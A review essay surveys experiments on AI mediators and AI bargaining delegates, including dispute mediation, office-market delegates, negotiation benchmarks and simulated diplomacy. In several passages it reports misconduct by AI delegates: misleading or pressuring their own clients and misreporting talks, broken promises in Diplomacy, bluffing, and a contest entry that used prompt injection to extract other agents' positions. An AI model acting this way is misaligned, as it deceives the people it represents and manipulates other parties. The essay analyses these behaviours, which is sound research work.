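In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people play an online seller in a dispute with a customer. The customer claims to have received the wrong basketball jersey for a sick nephew, and the seller thinks the customer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other, and they argue about a refund, the reviews and who should apologize. GPT-4o played the customer in every dispute because the researchers wanted to be sure the customer would show anger.

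Some sellers had no mediator. Others had either a person recruited online who had read a short set of instructions, or an AI mediator working from the same text. In the AI version, a small model rated how much intervention was needed at each moment, from one to ten. When the rating was above seven, the larger GPT-5 wrote a message. Both kinds of mediator could see how each side had divided 100 points among the issues, so they did not have to get this information from the negotiators.

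The AI mediator was much more specific than the human ones. It suggested a trade at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. For example, it suggested that the customer return the jersey for a full refund but pay for shipping, and that both sides update their reviews. The human mediators' suggestions were more like reminders that everybody would have to compromise.

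Sellers also calmed down slightly after the AI intervened. Hale and Gratch used another language model to rate the emotions in each message on a scale from 0 to 1. The sellers' negative emotion fell from 0.24 just before the AI mediator's messages to 0.18 just after them. It did not fall significantly around the human mediators' messages. For the disputes without a mediator, the small model marked when it would have intervened, and the sellers' negative emotion did not fall significantly at those points either. This makes it less likely that the sellers were cooling off on their own.

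The measurements of emotion are weak. The model's ratings of anger correlated moderately with those of human readers (0.58), but its ratings of sadness and fear barely did (0.10 and 0.03), and both still counted toward the total for negative emotion. For anger alone, the difference between the three groups fell just short of statistical significance. A seller's next message may also be a reply to the mediator, and a seller can be polite to the mediator while still furious with the customer.

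The calmer tone did not clearly lead to more settlements. The parties walked away in 26 of 55 disputes with an AI mediator (47%), 32 of 59 without a mediator (54%) and 29 of 50 with a human one (58%). Differences this large could easily arise by chance (*p* = .53). Researchers would need about 340 disputes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 58% with a human mediator and 47% with an AI.

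The evidence on joint gains is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. Hale and Gratch measured how much room each pair had to trade using the formula

potential = 1 − (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

where **a** and **b** list the points that the two sides gave to each issue. The result is 0 if both sides weigh the issues identically and 1 if they care about entirely different ones. For the laboratory and the drug company, with weights of 70–30 and 30–70, it is about 0.28. A seller with the average weights in this experiment would score only about 0.08 against the customer, so many of the disputes probably offered little to trade.

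As the potential rose, disputes with the AI mediator tended to produce more joint points than those with human mediators, but this interaction was only marginally significant (*p* = .056, against the usual threshold of .05). Walkaways counted as zero points, so the result reflects both how good the deals were and how often the parties reached one. It suggests that the AI may have created more value than an untrained person when there was something to trade. The test left out disputes without a mediator, so it doesn't show whether the AI created more value than the parties would have created alone.

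Using GPT-4o as the customer adds further uncertainty, because it might accept another model's sensible compromise more readily than a real customer would. With an AI mediator, two of the three participants in the dispute were language models made by the same company. Hale and Gratch say that the results may not carry over to disputes between two people.

### Preparing each side beforehand

Some of a mediator's most useful work can happen before the parties meet. In a survey of more than 1,000 mediators cited by Bergen and Kraus, 34% skipped substantive conversations with the parties before the first session in civil cases, and 61% did so in family cases. A program that could hold these conversations cheaply could be useful without outperforming a professional, because in many cases no professional holds them.

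The roommate study by Bergen and Kraus is also one of the few to compare an AI mediator with professionals. The program estimated the students' preferences more accurately than the professionals did and raised trust in the mediator by about as much. On a five-point scale, trust rose from 2.80 to 3.47 with the program and from 3.09 to 3.73 with a human. Confidence that the outcome would be good for everyone also rose by similar amounts. Only the human mediators significantly increased students' confidence in their own negotiating, and only the program made them feel better prepared to stick to their principles. Neither significantly improved students' readiness to see the dispute from the other side, a main purpose of preparing people for mediation.

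In the first study, a separate module checked every message before the student saw it, but it rejected only 2.6% of them and let the excessive flattery through because each compliment was harmless by itself. In the second study, with 22 students, Bergen and Kraus told the program to challenge vague answers and gave the module stricter rules, and it rejected 22.2% of messages. These changes stopped the flattery, but the increase in trust was no longer statistically significant. With so few students, this may be due to chance, though people may also trust a mediator a little less when it challenges them.

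None of these students went on to negotiate. The other two roommates were fictional, and the results are the students' own ratings immediately after the conversation. A student who feels ready to stand firm may reach a worse agreement, or none. Bergen and Kraus also did not report whether the new instructions made students more flexible about the disputed issues, although flexibility was the reason for worrying about flattery.

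### Drafting a statement for a group

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the Habermas Machine with more than 5,700 people in Britain. Each member of a small group privately wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system held a simulated election with these predicted rankings and showed the group the winning statement. Members then criticized the statement privately, and the system wrote a new version.

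In 75 of the groups, the researchers picked a member at random to write a statement that would compete with the machine's. They gave that person some training and offered a bonus if the group preferred their statement. Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs, though it took only seconds to produce. Members' views on the issues moved closer together after they used the machine, but not when people only read each other's opinions.

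Later work has raised doubts about the method's fairness and scalability. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, note that the machine's first drafts reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but its revisions gave the minority too much weight. If this happened in a negotiation, parties could learn to object loudly to every draft. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes the scholar Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not think discussion should be steered toward consensus. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but people must still find time to read and reply. Its remedy is to have AI representatives deliberate for them.

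A shared statement is also much easier to accept than a bargain, because someone who endorses a paragraph about the voting age gives up nothing. The laboratory and the company could both endorse a paragraph on the value of open science and be no closer to settling who owns the patents.

### From volunteers to companies and governments

Small businesses that write their own contracts are probably the closest real-world counterpart to the pairs in the web-domain experiment. They may well forget to specify when payment is due, and a mediator that reminds them would be useful. Large companies have lawyers and standard contracts to cover such terms, so an AI mediator would have to find trades that the lawyers had missed. Yang and Nyarko's results provide little evidence of how often it could.

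Trust is a bigger obstacle. The volunteers could paste their confidential instructions into the chat because the secrets were fictional and they would probably never meet their partner again. A diplomat who did the same with instructions from the foreign ministry might be committing a crime. The evidence Yang and Nyarko cite on whether people are more open with a machine than with a human interviewer is mixed, and it comes from personal and clinical conversations. Nobody in the mediation experiments had to judge whether a rival, or the company running the AI, might obtain an employer's secrets.

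The volunteers also didn't need anyone else to approve their agreements. A government negotiator usually has to get a deal past ministers, a legislature or allies, and a union leader may need the members' votes, so terms that satisfy both negotiators can still fail to win approval. Revising a signed deal is especially risky because it gives opponents on each side a second chance to attack it. A neutral mediator might have an advantage here, since research has found that people tend to judge terms more favorably when a neutral party proposes them than when the other side does. A minister could therefore find it easier to defend a mediator's compromise than a rival's offer.

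Higher stakes could change the results in either direction. With millions of dollars to gain, people would read the proposals more carefully and perhaps find more to trade. They would also have more reason to mislead the mediator, which was hardly worth the effort for a bonus of $3. The experiments did not test commitment problems, because nobody in them could sign an agreement and later break it.

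Most of the human mediators were novices, and no experiment here shows that an AI would do better than the experienced diplomats governments can find in a serious crisis. This matters less for contract talks and minor disputes, because most of them have no mediator at all, and an AI mediator only has to be better than none. For these, the evidence supports using an AI mediator to tidy up and extend simple agreements and, more tentatively, to calm arguments. The experiments add little to the case for speeding up development, because companies would probably pay for both uses and none of the experiments tested a tool for governments.

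Researchers could bring these experiments closer to real negotiations without access to diplomats. They could hire experienced negotiators, assign points to every outcome, and compare the AI with both a professional mediator and a standard contract. They could also give each negotiator a constituent, another participant who sees only the final text and can reject it.

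## Experiments in which AI bargains for one side

An AI delegate, unlike a neutral mediator, bargains for one party. If one party's delegate is more capable than the other's, it could use that advantage to find more joint gains or to take a larger share of them. In most experiments so far, the two sides negotiate only the price of a single item, so once they agree to trade, every extra dollar for one comes from the other.

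### Anthropic's office market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when 69 employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, let AI delegates buy and sell belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices, and how their delegate should behave. Each volunteer had $100 to spend. The delegates then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without asking the volunteers to approve anything.

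Anthropic ran the same market four times in parallel. In two runs, every delegate used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The volunteers did not know that the models differed, and they learned which run was real only after they had completed a survey. The real run used only Opus. Its delegates made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned, and the volunteers then exchanged the actual goods.

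Because 161 items sold in at least two of the runs, Anthropic could compare prices for the same item under different delegates. It estimated the model

price = item effect + run effect + *a* × (Opus seller) + *b* × (Opus buyer) + error

where the item effect accounts for what each item is worth, and each term in brackets is 1 if Opus played that role and 0 if Haiku did. An Opus seller got $2.68 more (*p* = .030) and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less (*p* = .015). The median price was $12 and the average was about $20, so the better model moved the price by roughly an eighth of the average. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was, with the same owner and the same buyer.

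If both sides switch from Haiku to Opus, the two effects almost cancel, and the price rises by only 23 cents. Each person therefore has a reason to want the better model, but when both have it, the pair gains nothing in terms of price alone.

People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. Some of these may have been good trades that Haiku would have missed, but each item could be sold only once, so Opus may also have won items that Haiku users wanted. Anthropic acknowledges a weakness in the price estimates too. The delegates chose whom to trade with, so an Opus seller may have got higher prices partly by finding keener buyers rather than by haggling better.

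### Why the weaker side did not notice

Afterward, the volunteers rated each deal's fairness on a seven-point scale, where 4 was balanced and either end meant the deal was unfair to one side. The average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku, and Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker model had not noticed their disadvantage. These averages are weaker evidence than they seem, because if the two ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, ratings of deals that Haiku lost as a buyer would have canceled out ratings of deals it lost as a seller.

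The other survey answers point the same way but are imprecise. People were more satisfied with Opus's deals by 0.22 points out of 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. With so few people, even a real preference of that size would usually fail to reach statistical significance.

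The volunteers could see all four sets of results when they gave these rankings. Some may have cared more about which things they got than about a couple of dollars. Outside an experiment, people would be even less likely to notice a difference, because they would see only one result.

A follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), also suggests that price was not the main issue. Employees in six offices sent AI delegates to trade books for them after a five-minute chat about their tastes. Delegates and their owners agreed on which book they preferred in 61% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Anthropic attributed most of the market's shortfall to what the delegates did not know about their owners, and less to how they traded.

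### Overspending and other failures

An earlier benchmark, *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), tested more models on larger purchases. Nine models bargained over a sample drawn from 100 real products, including electronics, vehicles and real estate. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost, so some sales were impossible unless the buyer overspent or the seller sold at a loss.

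When DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, faced a weaker one, it usually got the better price. Weaker buyers paid 1–2% more than DeepSeek-R1 paid when it bargained against itself, and weaker sellers received 7–14% less. These figures come from only the 39 negotiations that every pairing completed, where the average price was about $1.4 million, so a few properties probably dominate the result.

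The models' failures may matter more than the differences in price, because some left a party worse off than having no deal. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, exceeded the buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases and sold below cost in 7.9%. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 2.2% and 0.7%. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* gives the example of a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone and whose AI delegate agreed to pay $900.

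Some delegates revealed a large budget and then paid more than the retail price. Others kept asking for discounts after the seller had named a final price, until they reached the 30-round limit. Buyers with more money also bargained less. The average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because a buyer who cannot afford the retail price can buy only at a discount.

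Developers can prevent the overspending without a better AI negotiator, since a few lines of ordinary code can block any payment above a limit. Settling too early is harder to detect because the buyer rarely learns what the seller would have accepted.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found a similar advantage for the stronger model when AI delegates bargained over supply contracts between companies. GPT-5.2 claimed a larger share than the weaker GPT-5-mini both as buyer and as seller, mostly by holding out longer. This did not reduce the total value, as unequal pairs captured 96.8% of what was available and equal pairs captured 96.1%. Between models from different developers, however, general capability did not reliably predict which side would get more. A company choosing a delegate would therefore have to test how well it bargains, not rely on overall scores alone.

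### Knowing what the other side wants

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether bargaining skill depends mainly on understanding the other side. If it does, a delegate that knows the other side's priorities should do especially well. The same model, Qwen3-235B, played both buyer and seller in a car sale that covered ten issues, from price and delivery to warranty and color. In some negotiations, one or both sides received a list of the other's priorities, sorted into critical, important and flexible.

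The scores below run from 0, for an outcome no better than walking away, to 1, for the best outcome the party could get. They are averages over completed deals.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

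Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer, hurt the seller, and made the talks fail more often. If a failed negotiation counts as zero, the seller's average falls from about 0.39 to 0.31.

Cosentino and colleagues used another language model to read the delegates' written reasoning and found that the delegates had understood the information they were given. Halfway through the talks, informed buyers identified the seller's main priorities with more than 70% accuracy. But the delegates didn't use this information to get something in return for concessions. Sellers who gave up the car model or interior they preferred got almost the same price as sellers who did not. The final price depended much more on the first price either side named than on how important price was to either side.

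The researchers then required each delegate, before every offer, to name one thing it would give up and one thing it wanted in return. The deals were no more efficient, and informed pairs failed to agree 20% of the time instead of 13%. The information helped the pair jointly more than it helped either side's strategy. When both sides had it, their deals came closer to the point where neither side could do better without the other doing worse.

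These results are compatible with those of Project Deal, in which Anthropic varied the model and gave neither delegate inside information. Cosentino and colleagues used the same model throughout and varied the information it received. A stronger model could get better prices by opening higher and waiting longer, without using information about the other side's priorities. In Project Deal, Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers competed for it. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $35.

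Small models are also poor at judging how strong their position is. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis*, simulated a house sale in which the seller would accept $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. People typically settled in the middle, at $230,000, but GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini usually settled at $225,000. When the researchers gave one side a better alternative or more time, the models mostly bargained as before. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models do not negotiate better, but they tested only four small OpenAI models, each bargaining against itself, so the experiment could not show whether a strong model would beat a weak one.

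The finding that informed delegates failed to exploit what they knew offers little reassurance, because the delegates were 2025 models and had only a ranked list, not exact weights. A conventional program that knew both sides' weights and reservation points could calculate a deal that the other side would only just accept, and the delegate would only have to keep insisting on it.

### Whether it helps to tell the delegate to be tough

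In Project Deal, some people asked their delegates to be friendly, while others told them to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Neither aggressive buyers nor aggressive sellers got significantly better results. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had set asking prices about $26 higher. Accounting for asking prices reduced the difference to about $1. This adjustment may go too far, because setting a high asking price is itself a way of bargaining hard. But the aggressive sellers may have asked for more because their items were more valuable.

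The result for buyers is inconclusive. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more on average, but the data would also fit a saving of $3, which is more than buyers saved by having Opus. *Project Swap* is better evidence that the model matters more than the instructions, because Anthropic re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions and got the same result.

Careful instructions can still make a large difference. In a competition organized by researchers at MIT, every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the agents differed only in the instructions people had written for them. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results from 253 entrants, whose agents conducted about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a lease and a job offer. According to MIT Sloan, the version later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*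 covers more than 180,000 negotiations.

The researchers had GPT-4.5 rate each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertive pursuit of one's own interests). Warm agents reached agreement more often. In the lease and job negotiations, this earned them more points overall, even though they earned fewer per deal. Dominant agents earned more per deal, but their deals created less value for the two sides together.

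These findings are correlations because nobody assigned warmth at random, and the people who wrote warm instructions may have been better at writing instructions in general. Each pair of agents met only once, so annoying a counterpart could not hurt an agent in later negotiations. Companies that renew contracts every year might benefit more from warmth than these agents did.

The entry that claimed the most value cheated by using prompt injection, which meant putting commands in its messages that made other agents reveal their positions. It then pressed them whenever they offered less than they had revealed. Its counterparts rated it among the worst agents in the competition. The entry with the best combined results told its agent to work through its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before the talks, and to keep that analysis hidden. It reached a deal in 81% of its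 negotiations and ranked near the top both for creating value and for claiming it. An agent can therefore be good at both, though it is unclear how much of this one's success came from its preparation and how much from its defenses against prompt injection.

Project Deal's volunteers mentioned their preferred style in a short interview, while the MIT entrants had days to test and revise their instructions. Giving an AI delegate a detailed method for preparing could have much more effect than telling it to be tough, which may have little. Organizations with experienced negotiators are better placed to write such a method.

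### Adviser, coach or delegate

Most negotiators will not want to delegate everything to an AI. *Choose Your Agent*, by Zhu and colleagues (not the Zhu who led the consumer benchmark), compared three kinds of AI help, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its 243 participants played in groups of three, trading colored chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Every group played one game with an adviser, one with a coach that commented on players' own offers, and one with a delegate that traded for them. Players could choose on each turn whether to use the AI.

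| Help available | Players who preferred it | Share of the possible gain that groups captured |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 54% |
| Adviser | 44% | 54% |
| Coach | 15% | 56% |
| Delegate | 19% | 62% |

People liked the adviser best because it left them in control, but groups did best with the delegate. The delegate's lead is only suggestive, because it was statistically significant on its own (*p* = .033) but not after the researchers corrected for making three comparisons (*p* = .10). The figure for groups without AI comes from an earlier experiment, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to have AI or not. When AI agents played all three positions in simulations, they captured only about 60%. People with the delegate did better than that even though they used it for only about half of their offers, which suggests that luck accounts for some of the delegate's lead.

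Zhu and colleagues argue that the delegate did better because its proposals didn't pass through what they call a "human filter", so nobody could weaken them. People with an adviser changed 29% of the offers it recommended, usually to make the trade smaller, and people with a coach rarely changed their minds about accepting or rejecting an offer.

The trading records only partly support this explanation. Successful offers made with the adviser's help were about as common as the delegate's and created almost as much value, 3.20 per trade against 3.29. Most of the difference came from offers that people made without AI, which created 3.11 per trade in the delegate games but only 2.68 in the adviser games. Players may have learned from the delegates' proposals, or stronger players may have been more likely to make their own offers when the only alternative was to give up control.

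In the delegate games, people with delegates did not appear to take advantage of people without them. Players who never used AI for their offers did slightly better than players who did, and better than people in the earlier experiment. Neither comparison is strong evidence, because players chose whether to use the AI. But the result differs from those of the price negotiations, perhaps because the players valued the chips differently and so could all gain by trading.

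### When the client is present

In most tests of AI delegates, the researchers write down the client's wishes in advance, and the delegate then negotiates without consulting the client. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, added a client, played by another language model, that the delegate could consult during the talks and that had to approve the final deal. They compared results with and without this client in 11,200 runs of seven bargaining games with eight models.

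Delegates with a client earned 13.7% more on average. They made smaller concessions and, in most of the games, more aggressive opening offers. The gains were largest when delegates negotiated a single price or split a sum of money, where one side can gain only at the other's expense. Having a client made no significant difference in two games that involved dividing several kinds of goods, where both sides could gain by trading.

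Having a client also made the delegates less honest. In 14.3% of negotiations, the delegate misled or wrongly pressured its own client, usually by misreporting what had happened in the talks. In one case, a delegate urged its client to accept a price by claiming that the seller would not go lower, although the seller had never said so. Misconduct toward the other side, such as false claims about earlier offers, rose from 2.6% to 5.5%. The share of negotiations in which a delegate presented its client's flexible preference as a fixed limit rose from 3% to 17%. This could block a deal that both clients would have accepted.

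The misconduct did not help the delegates get better deals. Much of it remained even when the client answered every question with a neutral phrase such as "I'll leave it to you", but the higher earnings then disappeared. Rates of misconduct varied widely between models, with Claude Haiku 4.5 misleading or pressuring its client in half of its negotiations and GPT-5.6 Terra in 1.6%.

Human clients may behave differently from simulated ones, and Pan and colleagues could not explain why the delegates' behavior changed. But the clients in this experiment could not see the messages between the two delegates, so they could not check what their own delegate told them. A company or ministry could avoid part of this problem by letting its staff read the other side's offers directly.

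### Unequal access for companies and governments

The three studies that paired stronger and weaker models all found that the stronger model could get more for its side. In the price negotiations, its advantage ranged from about 1% to 14% of the price. A lopsided deal can still leave the weaker party slightly better off than no deal. A weaker model does the most harm when it accepts terms that its own side should have refused.

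These percentages may not apply to larger negotiations. When companies invite competing bids, there is often little room to move the price, and even a very skilled delegate cannot push the other side beyond its reservation point, the worst terms it would accept. A government that urgently needs a deal and has no good alternative could lose much more. Its officials would probably use an AI adviser and keep the final decision, but none of these experiments gave one side a better adviser than the other.

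Price should rarely keep a large organization from using a model as good as its counterpart's. On a $100 million contract, a 2% advantage is worth $2 million, so both sides would have good reason to buy the best model available. One side is more likely to be at a disadvantage when a developer keeps its strongest model to itself, when security rules prevent a ministry from using a commercial model, or when a small country or company lacks the staff to prepare an AI delegate and check its work. An envoy might also face a counterpart who uses no AI.

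Price advantages largely cancel out when both sides have equally good delegates, so hurrying to build delegates that only bargain harder over price has little public benefit, and companies will pay for them anyway. There is a stronger case for early work on delegates that find trades across several issues and report honestly to their clients. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, reports that Anthropic is consulting law firms about how an AI delegate can defend its client without crushing the opposing party.

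Project Deal is a reasonable guide to routine purchasing, where an organization makes many small deals, price matters most and nobody reviews each deal closely. It is a poor guide to mergers or treaties because their negotiators usually trade several issues at once, need approval from people who aren't at the talks, and have to worry about whether the other side will keep its word. The car sale and supply contract negotiations are somewhat closer to such talks, but only AI agents took part, and they had no reputation to protect or future dealings to consider.

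## Simulated diplomacy and mediation

Governments negotiate in secret, and nobody can rerun a peace conference with a different mediator to see whether it would have gone better. Researchers therefore have language models play the governments and repeat the talks many times. These simulations are a good way to find out how an AI system fails and which of two models does better at the same task. They cannot show that real governments would accept a deal or keep it, because simulated governments lose nothing if the deal collapses.

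Such tests appear to be scarce. Of the 12 foreign-policy evaluations that Pozniak and Sania counted, most give the AI the role of a party or an adviser, and only a few simulate a mediator.

### Promises in the board game Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power and compete for 34 supply centers on a map. A player wins by capturing 18 of them. Before each move, the players send each other private messages. They then submit their orders at the same time, and no rule makes them keep the promises they made.

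Cicero, a system that Meta published in 2022, played the game Diplomacy about as well as people do. It combined a small language model with separate planning algorithms, and Meta trained it on records of human games. Wongkamjan and colleagues reexamined it in 2024 and concluded that it won mainly through better strategy rather than better communication.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes software that lets any language model play the board game Diplomacy without special training. The software turns the board into text and lists the legal moves. Each ranked model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model. Larger models generally did better, and OpenAI's o3 came first.

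For four of the models, the researchers also had GPT-4o pick out France's promises and compare them with its next orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51%. The models broke 10–30% of their promises to stay neutral, but 60–78% of those to join an attack and 66–76% of those to support another unit.

Duffy and colleagues call these broken promises betrayals and suggest that the models keep the promises that restrict them least. Some may have been mistakes, however. GPT-4o counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and the game rejected 6–14% of the models' orders as invalid. The models had particular trouble writing valid support orders. Betrayals and mistakes both hurt an ally, but better software could fix the mistakes.

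In another test, every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and Turkey had to win them over. A message posing as an administrator's command worked 31% of the time and lying worked 11%, while appeals to reason, empathy or fairness rarely worked. This is weak evidence against honest mediation, because all the targets ran on Mistral-Small, a small model that had received no warning about such tricks.

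The wording of the instructions also mattered a great deal. Another small model went from winning three games out of ten to winning nine after the researchers told it, in effect, that defensive orders never win. A model's apparent character in a simulation may therefore partly reflect its prompt.

Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, compared how models and people write. They first labeled messages from human games for eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologizing. Players who used any of these tactics more tended to gain more territory that game year. The correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24), and players in a strong position may have had more to discuss.

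Three small models then each wrote a reply at 1,000 points taken from the human games. The one that differed most from people had learned its reasoning largely from math and coding. Further training on 18,420 messages from successful human players brought all three closer to the human style, although they still differed from people in how they reassured others and shared personal thoughts. Li and colleagues did not have the retrained models play full games, so it is unknown whether sounding more human would have helped them, though Cicero's record suggests it might not help much.

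The board game Diplomacy leaves little room for joint gains, because only one player can hold each supply center. It is a better test of whether agents keep promises that nobody enforces.

### Advice and conduct in a crisis

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tests the advice that models give to governments. Researchers at a Washington think tank and the company Scale AI wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. They then swapped in different countries to produce 66,473 multiple-choice questions for seven models released in 2024.

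Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also tended to recommend less force and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. An adviser built on one of these models might give two governments different advice in the same situation.

Jensen and colleagues point out that these questions have no correct answers. The answer options also limit the results. In one scenario, a country wants to reopen a border treaty, and the model must recommend either accepting the border or sending troops to occupy the disputed area. It cannot recommend talks without troops. The scores show which way a model leans when it has to pick a side, but they are little evidence of whether it would look for a compromise.

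Other researchers let models act out a crisis over several rounds. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues studied the risk of escalation when language models ran countries in simulated wargames. In some early simulations, models escalated unpredictably, even to nuclear weapons, but another early study found that using AI did not necessarily lead to escalation.

Newer models have not clearly become more conciliatory. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

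These results are a warning for any government that wants an AI adviser in a crisis. They are less informative about AI mediators, because a mediator has no territory to defend and the same model may behave differently in that role. But if models playing leaders never back down, they are poor stand-ins for governments in tests of an AI mediator, because real governments sometimes do, as the Soviet Union did over Cuba in 1962.

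### Why models refused peace in a strategy game

Low rates of agreement can also come from the rules of a simulation. In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), 15 models played 54 matches of a two-player war game on a small map, where each side could see only part of the other's position. A player could win by destroying the enemy's base with tanks or a nuclear bomb. The models accepted only 1 of 14 peace proposals and 3 of 46 ceasefire proposals.

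A win was worth 3 points, a loss nothing, and peace 1 point for each side. Suppose a player has a probability *p* of winning if the match continues, and that one side or the other will win. Fighting on is then worth 3*p* points, so the player should accept peace only if

3*p* < 1, or *p* < 1/3

The opponent wins with probability 1 − *p* and should accept only if that is also below 1/3. Since *p* and 1 − *p* cannot both be below 1/3, players who agree on the odds never both prefer peace, and the bargaining range is empty.

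Fearon's argument that a settlement should exist depends on war destroying value. But in this game, two players share 3 points if they fight and only 2 if they make peace. For evenly matched players, peace would be worthwhile if the chance of mutual destruction, which scores zero for both, were above one in three. Mutual destruction never happened in the 54 matches.

The ceasefires had a different flaw, which was that they banned ordinary attacks for three turns but still allowed a nuclear launch, though it required more uranium than usual. Whichever side was closer to a bomb could use the pause to finish it safely, so the other side had good reason to refuse. Neither side could see or inspect the other's uranium stocks. A human mediator would probably have suggested a ceasefire that covered the bomb and included inspections, but this was not possible under the rules.

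The only peace deal came from a bluff. DeepSeek V4 Pro told GLM 5.2 that it had the 25 units of uranium needed for a launch, when it had 24. GLM 5.2, which had 11, treated the threat as real and accepted a draw. Ricci describes this as successful deterrence. But DeepSeek was probably a turn or so away from a launch that would have earned it 3 points, so the bluff seems to have left it with a worse result.

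The acceptance figures therefore mostly reflect the models' incentives and do not show that language models are bad at making peace. If peace were worth 2 points to each side, frequent refusals would be evidence of failure, because evenly matched players would get 2 points by settling and an average of 1.5 by fighting.

### Speaking for a government in trade talks

Some researchers start from real records instead of inventing a conflict. *TRADEVERSE* (Banerjee and Dasgupta, 2026) uses the minutes of World Trade Organization committees, where governments challenge each other's trade rules. It covers 1,170 disputes from 1995 to 2026, which took up an average of about six meetings each. One dispute ran for 20 years. For example, China complained about Türkiye's extra tariff on Chinese electric cars. Türkiye first thanked China for its interest, and six months later defended the tariff as protection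 for a young industry.

Six models read the minutes of each dispute and wrote the accused government's final statement. The statements were fluent and suitably diplomatic but shared little specific content with the real ones. Five of the six models did better with the minutes of earlier meetings as well as the last one, so they made some use of the history.

A statement that differs from the real one is not necessarily worse. A government's statement at the last meeting may depend on a decision made in its capital that no transcript records. The test also involves no bargaining, so a model could do well on it and still be unable to suggest terms that would settle the dispute.

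In another of the tests, the models identified the accused government in 81–93% of cases even with every country's name removed, apparently from the products, measures and legal arguments. The minutes are public, so the models may have memorized some of them in training. Even so, if a ministry deletes the names from a document before giving it to an AI system, that may not hide whose document it is.

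The models were right more often about Western governments (92–98%) than about others (75–91%). Removing the European Union, the most frequent respondent, narrowed but did not close the gap. Banerjee and Dasgupta suggest that the models may have been trained on more data about Western countries. A mediator with the same imbalance might anticipate one side's concerns but need the other side to explain its own.

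### Whether a mediator would treat both sides alike

A mediator between states usually has to work in several languages. In *The Shibboleth Effect*, Mehmetcik (2026) ran the same fictional maritime crisis in English and Turkish. The crisis resembled the disputes between Greece and Turkey. Six models played the countries and institutions involved, and GPT-4o rated how coercive each public statement was on a scale from 0 to 1.

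| Model and role | English | Turkish |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4, playing a country like Greece | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o, playing a country like Turkey | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, playing a country like the United States | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1, playing an international maritime council | 0.87 | 0.76 |

The differences were statistically significant for Llama-4, Gemini and DeepSeek-R1. The language affected tone but did not significantly change how much any of the models conceded.

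The cause of the effect is hard to determine. Each model played only one role, so a change may come from the role as much as from the model. The models were also replying to each other, so Gemini may have softened partly because the other players said different things in Turkish. In an earlier experiment, GPT-5.5 became much more coercive in Turkish. Mehmetcik attributes GPT-4o's steadiness to improvements OpenAI made between the two models, but GPT-4o is the older model.

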